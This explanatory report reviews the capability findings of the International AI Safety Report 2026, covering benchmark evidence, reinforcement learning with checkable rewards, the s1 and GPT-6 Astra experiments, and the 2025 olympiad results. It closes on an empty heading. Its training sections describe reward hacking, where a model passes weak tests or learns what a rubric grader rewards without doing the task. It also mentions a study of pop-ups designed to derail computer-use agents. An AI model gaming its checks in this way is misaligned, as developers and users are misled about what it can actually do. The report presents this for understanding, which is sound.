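# Capability findings of the International AI Safety Report 2026

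## What the report is and what it says AI could do

The *International AI Safety Report* is a recurring review of research on what advanced AI can do, what risks it brings and how people can manage them. The second edition came out on 3 February 2026, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI had improved quickly during 2025, above all in mathematics, coding and autonomous work, but that the best systems still failed at some tasks that look simple. Because the report synthesizes existing research, each capability finding rests on a test that somebody else designed and ran, and readers have to look at that test to judge how much weight to give the finding.

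The series began with the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the governments present agreed to support a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. The UK Government commissioned the work, according to PR Newswire's announcement of the new edition, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute hosts the secretariat. An interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), appeared in May 2024. The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), followed in January 2025.

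By October 2025, Bengio had concluded that AI was moving too quickly for one publication a year, and the team put out two shorter Key Updates. The first, *International AI Safety Report 2025* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), reviewed capabilities and several risks. The second, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) published in November under the same main title, covered safeguards and risk management and has little on capabilities.

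### Who wrote it, and on what evidence

The writing team for 2026 had over 30 members, with Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl as lead writers. The figure in most descriptions, "over 100 experts", also includes advisers and panel members. Outside specialists read the early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to a panel of experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, to senior advisers including Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan, and to reviewers from industry and civil society. The industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the companies whose products the report assesses could comment on it.

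The writers had full discretion over the content and took up these reviewers' comments where they thought it appropriate. The panel gave technical feedback only. The writers also state in a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of Bengio, any individual contributor or any government that supported the work. A claim in the report is best read as the judgement of an expert team that many well-placed people had the chance to criticise, not as a statement signed by 30 governments. The panel's membership also seems to have changed. In 2025 it included an official from the US Department of Commerce, but the 2026 writers do not name the United States among the countries represented (they introduce their list with "including", so it may be incomplete).

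The International AI Safety Report 2026 makes no specific policy recommendations. It covers only "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and leaves out some topics from the first edition, such as bias, privacy and copyright. Its capability findings therefore describe the strongest systems of the time, which were not necessarily the ones most people used.

The report draws on work "published before December 2025", so by December 2026 nearly all of its evidence is at least a year old. The newest systems among its examples are OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first edition shows that even a short delay can matter. Its writers finished on 5 December 2024, and before publication in January OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, that were well above those of any earlier model on several of the field's hardest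 tests. Bengio had to add a note at the front saying that o3 had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, including Bengio, had until recently thought out of reach.

An asterisk in the reference list marks a reference as industry-affiliated, which means that a for-profit AI company published it or that more than half of its authors are affiliated with one. This helps a sceptical reader, but the mark depends on who wrote or published the reference, and the result itself may have come from elsewhere. The main citation for the olympiad finding, for example, has no asterisk because it is a news article in *Nature*, but the article is about models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Starred references can also be unflattering to AI. One of them, a 2024 preprint by Mirzadeh and colleagues, is the source for the finding that accuracy on maths problems can fall significantly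 when the question includes irrelevant information.

### Models, systems, agents and benchmarks

The report covers *general-purpose AI*, meaning AI that can perform many kinds of task rather than one specialised function. A *model* is the trained program, such as GPT-5. A *system* is what people use, such as ChatGPT, and combines one or more models with components such as a chat interface, content filters and web access. An *AI agent* is a model with tools and software that let it pursue a goal over many steps with little human help. The tools might be a memory, a web browser or control of a computer. Developers call the tools and the code that connects them to the model *scaffolding*.

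The same model can get mediocre or excellent scores depending on the system its users have built around it. In the first edition, Bengio cited a review of 16 techniques for improving a model after its initial training. The techniques generally used less than 1% of the computing power of that initial training, and they improved capabilities about as much as a fivefold increase in training resources would have. Scores also depend on how much computing power the model gets per question, especially for *reasoning systems*, which write out intermediate steps before they give a final answer and which account for much of the progress in 2025. A claim that AI can do a task therefore means that some model did it with particular tools and a particular amount of computing power.

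Most of the evidence on capabilities comes from *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. Bengio and colleagues warn repeatedly that benchmark scores tend to overstate how useful a system is in practice, a problem they call the evaluation gap.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 describes AI capabilities as *jagged*, meaning that they are strong on some hard tasks and weak on some easier ones. It gives no source for the term. The most likely source is a 2023 Harvard Business School working paper in its reference list, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, which reports a field experiment on how AI affects knowledge workers' productivity and the quality of their work. The report cites the paper for its productivity results, not for the term, so this origin is plausible but undocumented.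 The report's first edition had already observed that AI systems "still make mistakes on easy problems in ways that humans do not".

### The capability findings as a checklist

The headline findings rest on fairly few sources. For the olympiad result, the report cites the *Nature* article by Castelvecchi and a preprint by Huang and Yang about Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For science, it cites Google's technical report on its Gemini 2.5 models, which gives the score, and the 2023 paper by Rein and colleagues that introduced the benchmark. The software figures come from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, mainly from a 2025 paper by Kwa and colleagues.

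For failures in counting and spatial reasoning, the report cites a 2024 conference paper by Wang and colleagues and a 2025 preprint by Vo and colleagues. Its citations for trouble with long tasks include Xu and colleagues (2024), Erdogan and colleagues (2025) and a 2024 paper on pop-ups by Zhang, Yu and Yang.

| Claim | Measure | Date | Cited source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad questions | Five of six problems solved under competition-like conditions | July 2025 | Castelvecchi; Huang and Yang |
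| Science questions at or above the level of PhD experts | Over 80% correct on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics | 2025 | Google; Rein and colleagues |
| Reliable completion of some software tasks that take a programmer about half an hour | 80% success rate; a year earlier the length was under 10 minutes | 2025 | Kwa and colleagues; METR |
| Failure at counting objects in an image | No figure | Studies from 2024 and 2025 | Wang and colleagues; Vo and colleagues |
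| Failure at reasoning about physical space | No figure | Studies from 2024 and 2025 | Wang and colleagues; Vo and colleagues |
| Failure to recover from basic errors in longer workflows | No figure; the example is a website pop-up that derails a whole task | Studies from 2024 and 2025 | Xu and colleagues; Erdogan and colleagues; Zhang, Yu and Yang |

Some of these rows are stronger evidence than others. The successes each have a number and a date in 2025, while the failures have no number and rest partly on papers from 2024, which can only have tested models that existed then. Some of the jaggedness may therefore come from comparing the best results of 2025 with the failures of older models, though probably not all of it. In the October update, Bengio and colleagues cited a further study in which leading models did much worse than humans at recognising different views of the same object.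 Measuring how jagged a given model is would require running both the hard and the easy tasks on that model.

The title *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-Ups* suggests that the pop-ups in this example were designed to mislead an agent, unlike ordinary advertisements.

Bengio and colleagues also vary the strength of their claim about science. In the introduction they write that AI answers PhD-level questions "as well as subject-matter experts", but in the chapter on future capabilities they write that leading models "exceed" such experts. They cite the 2023 benchmark paper for the stronger claim. That paper can supply the experts' score, but it predates the 2025 models, so the comparison needs a second source for the models' scores.

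The findings reached the press in a stronger form than in the report's own summary. The release that PR Newswire carried on 3 February described AI as exceeding PhD-level experts and completing some software tasks of "multiple hours", while the summary gives half an hour. Both software figures have a basis in the report, but the longer one, just over two hours, applies at a 50% success rate, and the release mentions no success rate. Two days later, the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) replaced the original without changing the capability wording. According to its closing note, the only differences are a link in the first paragraph and an additional quotation.

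### What "most experts agree" AI can and cannot do

In their section on current capabilities, Bengio and colleagues list what "most experts agree" that general-purpose AI can and cannot do. The interim report and the first edition had similar lists. The last column below gives the 2026 list in full, and the other two show the earlier lists.

| | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
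| **Can** | | | |
| Conversation | Fluent over several turns | Fluent in many languages | Fluent in many languages |
| Code | Assist programmers and write short programs | Assist programmers and do small- to medium-sized software engineering tasks | Write and debug code for narrow, well-defined software tasks |
| Maths and science | Textbook problems | Textbook problems up to graduate level | Well-posed, exam-style problems at graduate level |
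| Images and video | Not listed | Images that are hard to tell from real photographs | Highly realistic images and short video clips |
| Information and research | Not listed | Find and summarise information from many sources | Contribute to research, for example through literature reviews and data analysis |
| Several kinds of data at once | Not listed | Work with text, video and speech together | Not listed |
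| **Cannot** | | | |
| Robotics | Useful tasks such as household work | Useful tasks such as household work | Useful tasks such as household work |
| False statements | Reliably avoid them | Consistently avoid them | Avoid them with very high reliability |
| Long projects | Not listed | Carry out multi-day programming or research projects independently | Carry out multi-day projects independently |
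| New ideas | Develop entirely novel complex ideas | Not listed | Solve maths and science problems that need novel insight or heavy compositional reasoning |
| Languages | Not listed | Not listed | Perform as well in languages with a much smaller digital presence than English |

The International AI Safety Report 2026 cites no survey or other source for its claim that "most experts agree" on these points, or for its two earlier lists. It does cite several surveys on the future of AI, including one in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about upcoming AI scores in mathematics. So "most experts agree" presumably means that the writing team thought these points uncontroversial and that no reviewer persuaded them otherwise. That carries some weight given who the reviewers were, but without a count, a reader cannot tell whether "most" means 60% of experts or 95%.

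It would also be hard to show that an entry is wrong, because it is unclear how narrow a narrow software task is or what counts as useful housework. Only the entry on long projects has a unit, and even there the report does not state how often an agent would have to succeed for the entry to move to the other list.

Across the columns, the "cannot" list grows from three entries to five, even though AI improved a great deal over that period, so the list's length is not a good measure of progress. The weakness described in the new entry on languages almost certainly existed earlier. The evidence for it includes a 2024 evaluation across 83 languages and another study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday US culture and 12% of those about Ethiopian culture.

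The entry on new ideas was on the list in May 2024 and gone by January 2025, and in 2026 a narrower entry, limited to maths and science, replaced it. "Compositional reasoning" in that entry means, roughly, reaching an answer by combining many parts that depend on one another. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* had already stated that the transformer, the design behind most current models, has limits on this kind of reasoning in principle, but that nobody knew how much they mattered in practice.

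The coding entry became more modest, changing from "small- to medium-sized software engineering tasks" to "narrow, well-defined software tasks", even though scores on software benchmarks were climbing steeply. The most likely explanation is that the writers had grown more careful about the gap between benchmarks and real work. The list describes late 2025 at the latest, so none of its "cannot" entries should be taken to describe AI in December 2026 without newer evidence.

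### What was new in February 2026

The findings have changed considerably since the first edition. In January 2025 Bengio reported that scores on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the science benchmark, had risen from 33% for GPT-4 in June 2023 to 49% for GPT-4o in May 2024 and 70% for OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. The o1-preview score matched that of experts with a PhD in the relevant field. A year later the figure was over 80%, exceeding the experts' performance.

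The first edition reported that o1 had scored 83% on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 13% for GPT-4o. A late note at the front of that edition added that o3 had improved significantly on earlier models in a set of hard tests, two of them in mathematics. By the second edition, AI had reached gold-medal level on the olympiad's own questions. The first edition also reported that agents could handle tasks of low to medium complexity but failed when a task needed many steps. On one set of 77 tasks, the leading models succeeded at nearly 40%, about the same as humans given up to 30 minutes per task.

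Some findings that seem new in the second edition are older. Bengio and colleagues write that leading models score over 90% on undergraduate-level exams in subjects from chemistry to law. The first edition already put that figure above 92%, and the 2026 edition's source is a 2024 OpenAI announcement.

The 2026 report's findings are much closer to those of the October update. Bengio and colleagues had by then reported the olympiad gold, with the same five out of six problems solved, and the length of task that agents complete half the time had grown from 18 minutes to over two hours within a year. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, the best models had risen from almost nothing at the start of 2024 to about 40% late that year and then to over 60%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from over 100 fields, they had risen from under 5% to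 about 26%. The update also covered weak spatial reasoning and the difference between test scores and real work.

The February report mostly changed the framing of current capabilities. It used the stricter 80% success rate for software tasks in its summary, stated without qualification that models exceed PhD-level experts, gave a longer list of things AI cannot do, and described the overall picture as "jagged".

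The October text is the better source on agents' trouble with long office-style tasks, because the February text describes it largely without scores. It reports that the best agents completed fewer than 40% of tasks in customer-service simulations that experts had judged realistic in 90% of cases. In a simulated small software firm, they completed 30% of 175 workplace tasks, such as gathering information and writing emails. On open-ended web tasks like planning a trip or making a purchase, the best model succeeded 12% of the time.

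## How longer reasoning and checkable answers produced the 2025 gains

Bengio and colleagues write that the improvements since January 2025 came increasingly from *post-training*, the training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of data, and from *inference-time compute*, the computing power a model uses to respond to a request. Earlier improvements had come mostly from making models larger and training them on more data. Post-training teaches a reasoning system to write useful intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, and writing a longer chain uses more inference-time compute.

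### Training on answers that a program can check

The main addition to post-training in 2025 was *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which the reward comes from a program that checks whether an answer is correct. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called it the new major stage of training in a review of the year (quoted in Willison, 2025). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the kinds of task that can be checked this way: mathematics, code that has to pass tests, formal logic, factual questions with answers in a database, and games that can be won or lost.

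Developers start by collecting problems with known answers. The model writes several attempts at each problem, which differ because it picks each word partly at random. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) defines the reward for an attempt as 1 if its final answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make the text of successful attempts more likely and that of failures less likely, and the process repeats with new attempts. Many versions also subtract a penalty if the model changes too much from its original version.

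The model can learn to reason without being shown how. Training makes habits such as splitting a problem into parts or rechecking a step more common, because attempts that use them are more likely to end in a correct answer. The reward depends only on that answer, so an attempt with a faulty step still earns the full reward if the answer is correct.

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a run in which a model wrote eight attempts per problem in Dafny, a programming language whose programs a verifier can prove correct. The algorithm compared each attempt with the other seven. If two of the eight are right, and a right attempt earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25. Each success is then 0.75 above average and each failure 0.25 below. Algorithms of this kind usually divide these differences by the standard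 deviation, here 0.43, which gives each success a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6.

If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. In this simple form, the method can therefore only strengthen what the model already gets right occasionally. The Dafny run reduced this limitation by giving partial credit for programs that compiled but did not pass the verifier. With partial credit, the average reward can rise without the model proving any more programs correct, so the paper does not treat the rising reward as proof of better ability.

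According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, the main advantage of RLVR is that it does not depend on a second model's imperfect judgement of what is good. An attempt can still pass the check without being correct, for example because the tests for a piece of code are too weak. This is a form of *reward hacking*, which means scoring well through a loophole without doing the intended task. Checkers are unreliable often enough to have prompted a synthesis of research on the problem, *Checking the Checkers* (2026).

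### The s1 experiment

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment behind the chart that Bengio and colleagues use to illustrate inference-time compute. Muennighoff's team wanted the simplest recipe for making a model improve when it reasons for longer. They chose 1,000 questions from a pool of 59,000 for difficulty, diversity and quality, and paired each with a chain of thought written by one of Google's Gemini models. They then trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an openly available Alibaba model, to imitate these examples. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips.

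Researchers controlled the length of the model's reasoning with a method called *budget forcing*. To shorten it, they inserted the marker that ends the chain of thought, which made the model answer. To lengthen it, they blocked that marker and added the word "Wait". The model then kept reasoning, often rechecking its work and sometimes correcting a mistake.

| Model | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | MATH500 (easier competition mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
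|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the starting model | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1 without budget forcing | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| s1 with budget forcing | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| OpenAI's o1-preview, for comparison | 44.6% | 85.5% | 73.3% |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so these percentages represent small numbers of solved problems. The starting model solved 8 and s1 solved 15. Adding "Wait" twice raised that to 16, and the best setting reached 17, but a difference of two problems is too small to be strong evidence. The benefit leveled off after about six extensions, and blocking the end marker too often sent the model into repetitive loops.

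The chart in the International AI Safety Report 2026 looks steeper than this because it includes very short reasoning budgets, at which s1 solved almost none of the AIME problems. Most of the slope therefore comes from letting the model finish its normal reasoning, and extending the reasoning beyond that point helped much less.

On the science questions, s1 scored well below o1-preview even with budget forcing, probably because many of the questions depend on facts, and a model that does not know a fact can rarely work it out by reasoning for longer.

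s1 only imitated examples, so the experiment also doesn't test RLVR. Muennighoff and colleagues got an AIME score of 36.7% with 1,000 questions picked at random from the pool and 53.3% with all 59,000, barely better than with the 1,000 they had selected for s1. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes the result to mean that the model already had a latent ability to reason after its initial training. That seems right, but the examples came from a stronger model that had already learned to reason, and the experiment doesn't show how to produce such a model.

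### When several attempts help

A model can also use extra computing power to write several separate answers and choose among them. Suppose it has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the attempts are independent, and a perfect checker picks out any correct answer. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right is 1 − 0.8ᵏ, which is 20% for one attempt, 59% for four, 83% for eight and 97% for sixteen.

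The calculation fails if the 20% is an average over different problems. A model that always solves the same fifth of the problems and never solves the rest would still score 20% after sixteen attempts at each.

It also fails if the checker makes mistakes. Suppose the checker passes every right answer but also one wrong answer in ten. Out of 100 attempts, it would pass the 20 right ones and 8 of the 80 wrong ones, so only 71% of the answers that pass are right. More attempts make it nearly certain that something will pass, but they cannot raise the success rate above 71%. An imperfect checker does the most damage on hard problems, where people would most like to use it. If only 1% of attempts are right, about 9% of the answers that pass would be correct.

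Without a checker, a system can choose the most common answer from many attempts, a method called *majority voting*. This works if the most common answer is right. If a model answers a question with two possible answers correctly 60% of the time, voting over 25 attempts raises its accuracy to about 85%. If it is right only 40% of the time, the same vote lowers its accuracy to about 15%.

This may explain two results that seem to conflict. Muennighoff and colleagues found that majority voting over up to 64 answers from the starting model did not match s1, and concluded that one long chain of thought works better than many separate attempts. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) reports that reasoning models told to skip the long chain of thought did as well as or better than usual when given enough attempts, while writing far less. But its measure counts a problem as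 solved if any attempt is right, which assumes a perfect checker. The *s1* comparison had no checker, and it compared s1 with a model that lacked s1's additional training. Developers combine the two approaches. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a later version, s1.1, that uses both budget forcing and majority voting.

It is not settled how much of the leading companies' progress came from training and how much from computing power at the time of use. *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 essay on the length of software tasks AI can finish, suggests that the fast growth of 2024 and 2025 came from scaling up reinforcement learning. It also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's view that computing power at the time of use was the main driver. Both explanations led its author to expect slower growth later.

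### Testing GPT-6 Astra without a chain of thought

In September 2026, researchers tested whether the high scores of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came entirely from what it writes before answering. They made it answer without any visible reasoning on 37 benchmarks from a suite called Think Fast, most of which require an answer one *token* long (a word or piece of a word).

| Benchmark, without chain of thought | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
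|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 64% | 89% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (arithmetic puzzles on a grid) | 3% | 15% |

The 89% on GPQA Diamond is higher than the "over 80%" that Bengio and colleagues reported for the best systems of 2025. Within about a year, a model no longer needed visible reasoning to match what the leading models had recently done with it. But Astra still mostly failed at Sudoku and KenKen, which require many steps that each depend on the last.

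The researchers also tried to estimate Astra's *time horizon*, here the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Astra scored 98% or more on ten benchmarks, which left too few hard tasks for a firm estimate. The data alone gave 2.5 hours, with an uncertainty range that started at 13 minutes and had no upper limit. When the researchers added ten hypothetical benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed Astra would fail them all, the estimate dropped to about 19 minutes. Their best guess was 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. A commenter fairly objected that the assumed failures largely determine the answer. The scores on individual benchmarks are better evidence than the time horizon.

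Astra may have seen the questions in old benchmarks during training. Subramani suspected this and wrote 24 new prompts, many of which require a chain of facts. For one of them, a model has to recall which inventor gave Belgrade's airport its name, count the letters in his surname, and answer with the chemical element that has that atomic number. Astra answered correctly in all 20 attempts, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was right 30% of the time. When the question identified Belgrade only as the capital farthest downstream on the Danube, Astra's accuracy fell to 70% and Sol's to 0%. When it also replaced the Danube's name with a description of the river as the one that flows through Albert Einstein's birthplace, Astra's accuracy fell to 20%. OpenAI's interface reported no hidden reasoning tokens on any attempt.

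Subramani estimates that Astra's limit is roughly four or five linked steps when some of the facts are rare, and Sol's is two or three. The questions Astra missed would take people who know the facts less than two minutes to answer, so the time a person needs for a task doesn't reliably predict whether a model can do it without writing anything down.

The September testers also added meaningless counting tokens to the prompt. Adding 500 of them raised Astra's score in competition mathematics by about 12 points. The tokens contained no reasoning, so the gain presumably came from the extra computation they allowed. On one test of strategic behaviour, though, adding a few tokens lowered the score.

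It is unclear why Astra is so much better at this. Subramani suspects a "looped" design, in which the model passes information through the same layers more than once before producing a token. Raschka treats reports of Astra's architecture as rumours. The tests do not show that training on chains of thought was unnecessary, since Astra may have learned from such training to do in one pass what older models had to write out.

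### Why mathematics and code gained most

Training by trial and error needs an enormous number of graded attempts. Toner's *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* gives this as the main reason companies trained reasoning models so heavily on mathematics and code, where programs can grade solutions at scale. Other reasons were that step-by-step thinking helps in these fields, coding tools make money, and AI companies employ many people who can judge code.

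Karpathy gave more exact conditions in another passage quoted by Willison (2025). A model can practise a task well if it can start over after each attempt, make many attempts efficiently and have the results scored. AI should therefore become uneven across tasks. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* predicted a "jagged edge of intelligence", with AI much stronger at tasks that are easy to verify.

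Patel (2026) concedes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that even within mathematics, AI's recent progress leans towards the parts that are easiest to verify, such as finding counterexamples, and away from building new theories. In a mid-2026 interview, Patel and Grant Sanderson, who runs the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, discussed why many real-world tasks do not fit training environments and why AI still lacks something that good writing needs.

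Checkability explains some of the things that Bengio and colleagues said AI could not do. Housework fails Karpathy's conditions because a robot's attempts are slow and somebody has to reset the kitchen after each one. Projects that last several days allow few attempts and are hard to score. But models also did badly at counting objects in an image and answering factual questions about Ethiopian culture, even though those answers are easy to check. These failures more likely come from how models process images and what their training data contains. Companies may also have done little training on these tasks, and an easily checked answer only helps if a company uses it in training.

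### Whether the gains spread

When reasoning models were new, Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* predicted that they would become superhuman mainly at abstract tasks whose answers are easy to verify. By late 2026 there was evidence for and against this. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, but cannot work as a video editor. Patel also argues that GPT-6 does nearly everything far better than GPT-3 did, and that reasoning models, first developed on school mathematics and simple coding, are now useful in many fields. Both points are probably true, but neither shows how much training on checkable problems contributed, because companies changed many other things between those models.

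Yin and colleagues ran a controlled experiment to separate that effect. They trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with the same algorithm, and each of their own runs used 5,000 prompts. One copy was trained on competition mathematics, with a checker scoring its answers. Another was trained on open-ended conversation, with a *reward model* scoring its responses. A reward model is a second model trained on human preferences to predict which responses people like, and this one was never given a correct answer. A third copy was trained on a mixture of both kinds of prompt, with the reward model scoring all its responses.

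| Training | MATH500 | AIME 2024–2026 | GPQA Diamond | HumanEval (short programs) | AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 7.7% | 43.4% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics, checker | 79.8% | 14.3% | 43.4% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2% | 11.7% | 49.0% | 82.3% | 61.2% |
| Both kinds of prompt, reward model | 78.6% | 12.9% | 49.0% | 81.1% | 54.0% |

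Training on mathematics carried over to programming almost completely, even though the training problems contained almost no code. It did not improve performance on the science questions, and it improved conversation about half as much as training on conversation did. More checkable data does not seem to close that gap. Another team's model, trained with a checker on 46 times as many questions from many subjects, scored 30.3% on the conversation test.

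The third row is more surprising because training on conversation raised mathematics and code scores nearly as much as training with a checker did. The copy trained with a checker did somewhat better on the hardest mathematics problems and on a second programming test, MBPP, where it scored 61.1% against 56.4%. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may have learned something about correctness. Both kinds of training also probably brought out mostly abilities the model already had. Nearly all of the gain in mathematics and code came within the first 1,000 prompts, which fits the result from s1.

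This is evidence against the simplest version of the checkability explanation, in which models improve only where a program can mark their answers. The result may not hold for the largest models, because leading companies train far longer and on much harder problems. Each run here took about three hours on eight chips, and the model could write at most 3,072 tokens per answer. Training with the checker still gave better results in the hardest mathematics and on one of the two programming tests, and that advantage might grow with longer training on harder problems. An AI judge scored the conversation tests, so those results partly measure which answers another model rates highly.

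Researchers are also trying to build something like a checker for tasks that have none. A common approach is to write a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a good answer, and have a model grade each attempt against it. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) uses this approach because judging an answer is often easier than producing one. The weakness is again the grader. *Checking the Checkers* cites a 2026 paper on reward hacking in rubric-based training, where a model can raise its marks by learning what the grader rewards.

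## Judging the olympiad gold-medal result

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students that began in 1959. Each country sends a team of six, but the contestants work alone, with pen and paper. They get three problems a day for two days, with four and a half hours each day. Each problem requires a written proof worth up to seven points, so a perfect score is 42.

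About 8% of contestants win gold, according to Google DeepMind's announcement of its result, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025). The score needed for gold changes every year, and ranged from 24 to 35 points between 2020 and 2025, according to a list in *What will be the cutoff for gold in IMO 2026?* on the forecasting site Manifold. The number of points is therefore more informative than the medal. In 2024, Google's AI systems scored 28, one point short of gold.

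In July 2025 the gold threshold was 35 points, the highest of those six years. An advanced version of Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model both scored exactly 35, so either would have received a silver with one point less. Each read the official problem statements, wrote its proofs in natural language, and got full marks on problems 1 to 5 but no points on problem 6. Only 26 of the 630 students scored higher, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025).

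### What the models solved

Problem 3 is a good example because it was the hardest of the five and its proof is short enough to outline. *IMO 2024 and 2025* (vEnhance, 2025) gives the full statement. (vEnhance is the online name of Evan Chen, a coach of the US team who helped grade this problem at the olympiad.) The problem concerns functions f that turn each positive integer into a positive integer. Such a function is "bonza" if f(a) divides bᵃ − f(b)^f(a) for all positive integers a and b. Contestants had to find the smallest number c such that f(n) is at most cn for every bonza function f and every positive integer n.

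The answer is 4, and a proof can go like this:

1. Choose a = b = n. Then f(n) divides nⁿ − f(n)^f(n). It also divides the second term, so it must divide nⁿ.
2. Trying prime numbers for a and b shows that there are two cases. Either f(n) = n for every n, or f(p) = 1 for every odd prime p. In the first case c = 1 would be enough, so the second case decides the answer.
3. In the second case, f(n) is always a power of 2. Suppose instead that an odd prime r divides f(n). Choosing a = n and b = r shows that f(n) divides rⁿ − 1, so r does too. But r divides rⁿ, so it cannot divide the number just below it.
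4. Choose a = n and b = 3. Since f(3) = 1, f(n) divides 3ⁿ − 1. The largest power of 2 that divides 3ⁿ − 1 is at most four times the largest power of 2 that divides n, so f(n) is at most 4n.
5. Some bonza function has to reach this limit. One that does has f(n) = 1 for odd n, f(4) = 16, and f(n) = 2 for all other even n.

The last step is easy to get wrong. vEnhance mentions a construction whose only mistake was f(2) = 8. By step 1, f(2) has to divide 2² = 4, but 8 looks natural because it is four times 2. Somebody who made this mistake would still give the right value of c, so it would go unnoticed on a contest like AIME, where only the final number counts.

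The proof takes care and persistence but no very surprising idea. Evan Chen (vEnhance) had a full solution on paper within about an hour, though he normally feels lucky to solve a third or sixth problem within four and a half hours. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) found that both companies' models took the same approach as Chen's reference solution, with minor variations.

Problem 6 was far harder. The task is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a grid of 2025 by 2025 squares so that each row and each column has exactly one uncovered square. Six students got full marks and 55 others got some points, according to Willison's (2025) blog post *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, which uses Google's title. Epoch AI concluded that no AI system had found the right number, let alone proved that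 it is the smallest.

OpenAI's model gave no answer to problem 6. Alexander Wei, who led the project (and is not the Wei behind the "verifier's law"), told Scientific American that this was a sign of progress, because models often give a false answer when they have no good one. The result is encouraging, but a single unanswered problem is little evidence that the model reliably avoids false answers.

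Epoch AI's main criticism is that the 2025 problems were a poor test. Chen rates the difficulty of olympiad problems, and he rated the first five between 5 and 25 and the sixth 50. Only one other olympiad since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or lower. AI systems had already solved harder problems than those five. Deep Think solved one rated 30, from the US national olympiad, in May 2025, and AlphaProof, one of Google's 2024 systems, solved one rated 40. The 2025 olympiad had no problems between the five that the gold-medal models solved and the one they failed, so it left a wide range of difficulty untested.

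Epoch AI therefore sees the result as progress more in reliability than in the difficulty of problems AI could solve. The ratings are one person's judgement, but the students' results also support this view, since 45 students tied on 35 points. The gain in reliability was still a real advance, because each model had only one submission per problem and produced five long proofs without a logical gap, in a format no program could check.

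### How the two results compare

| Check | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who graded the proofs | IMO coordinators, the contest's own graders | Three former IMO medallists, who had to agree on each score |
| Availability of the model | Not public; Google planned to give a version to testers and then to subscribers | Not public; OpenAI planned no release at this level for several months |
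| Time | Within the 4.5-hour limit | Two sessions of 4.5 hours |
| Computing power | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Attempts | One submission, after exploring several solutions in parallel | One submission; number of internal attempts undisclosed |
| Outside tools | None, and no internet | None, and no internet |
| Special preparation | Extra training on proofs, a collection of good solutions, and general hints about IMO problems | Training on selected mathematics data; OpenAI described its methods as general-purpose |

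Google's claim is better supported on grading, while OpenAI has the stronger case that its method is general. Google's hints do not appear to have included anything about the 2025 problems, and human contestants also study old solutions and learn standard tricks. But the hints make the result weaker evidence of what the model could do in a field where nobody had prepared such material.

AI systems could not take part in the olympiad as contestants, but Google had arranged for the organisers to grade its answers. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) therefore gives the wrong impression when it reports that only Google "officially entered the competition".

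### The dispute over grading

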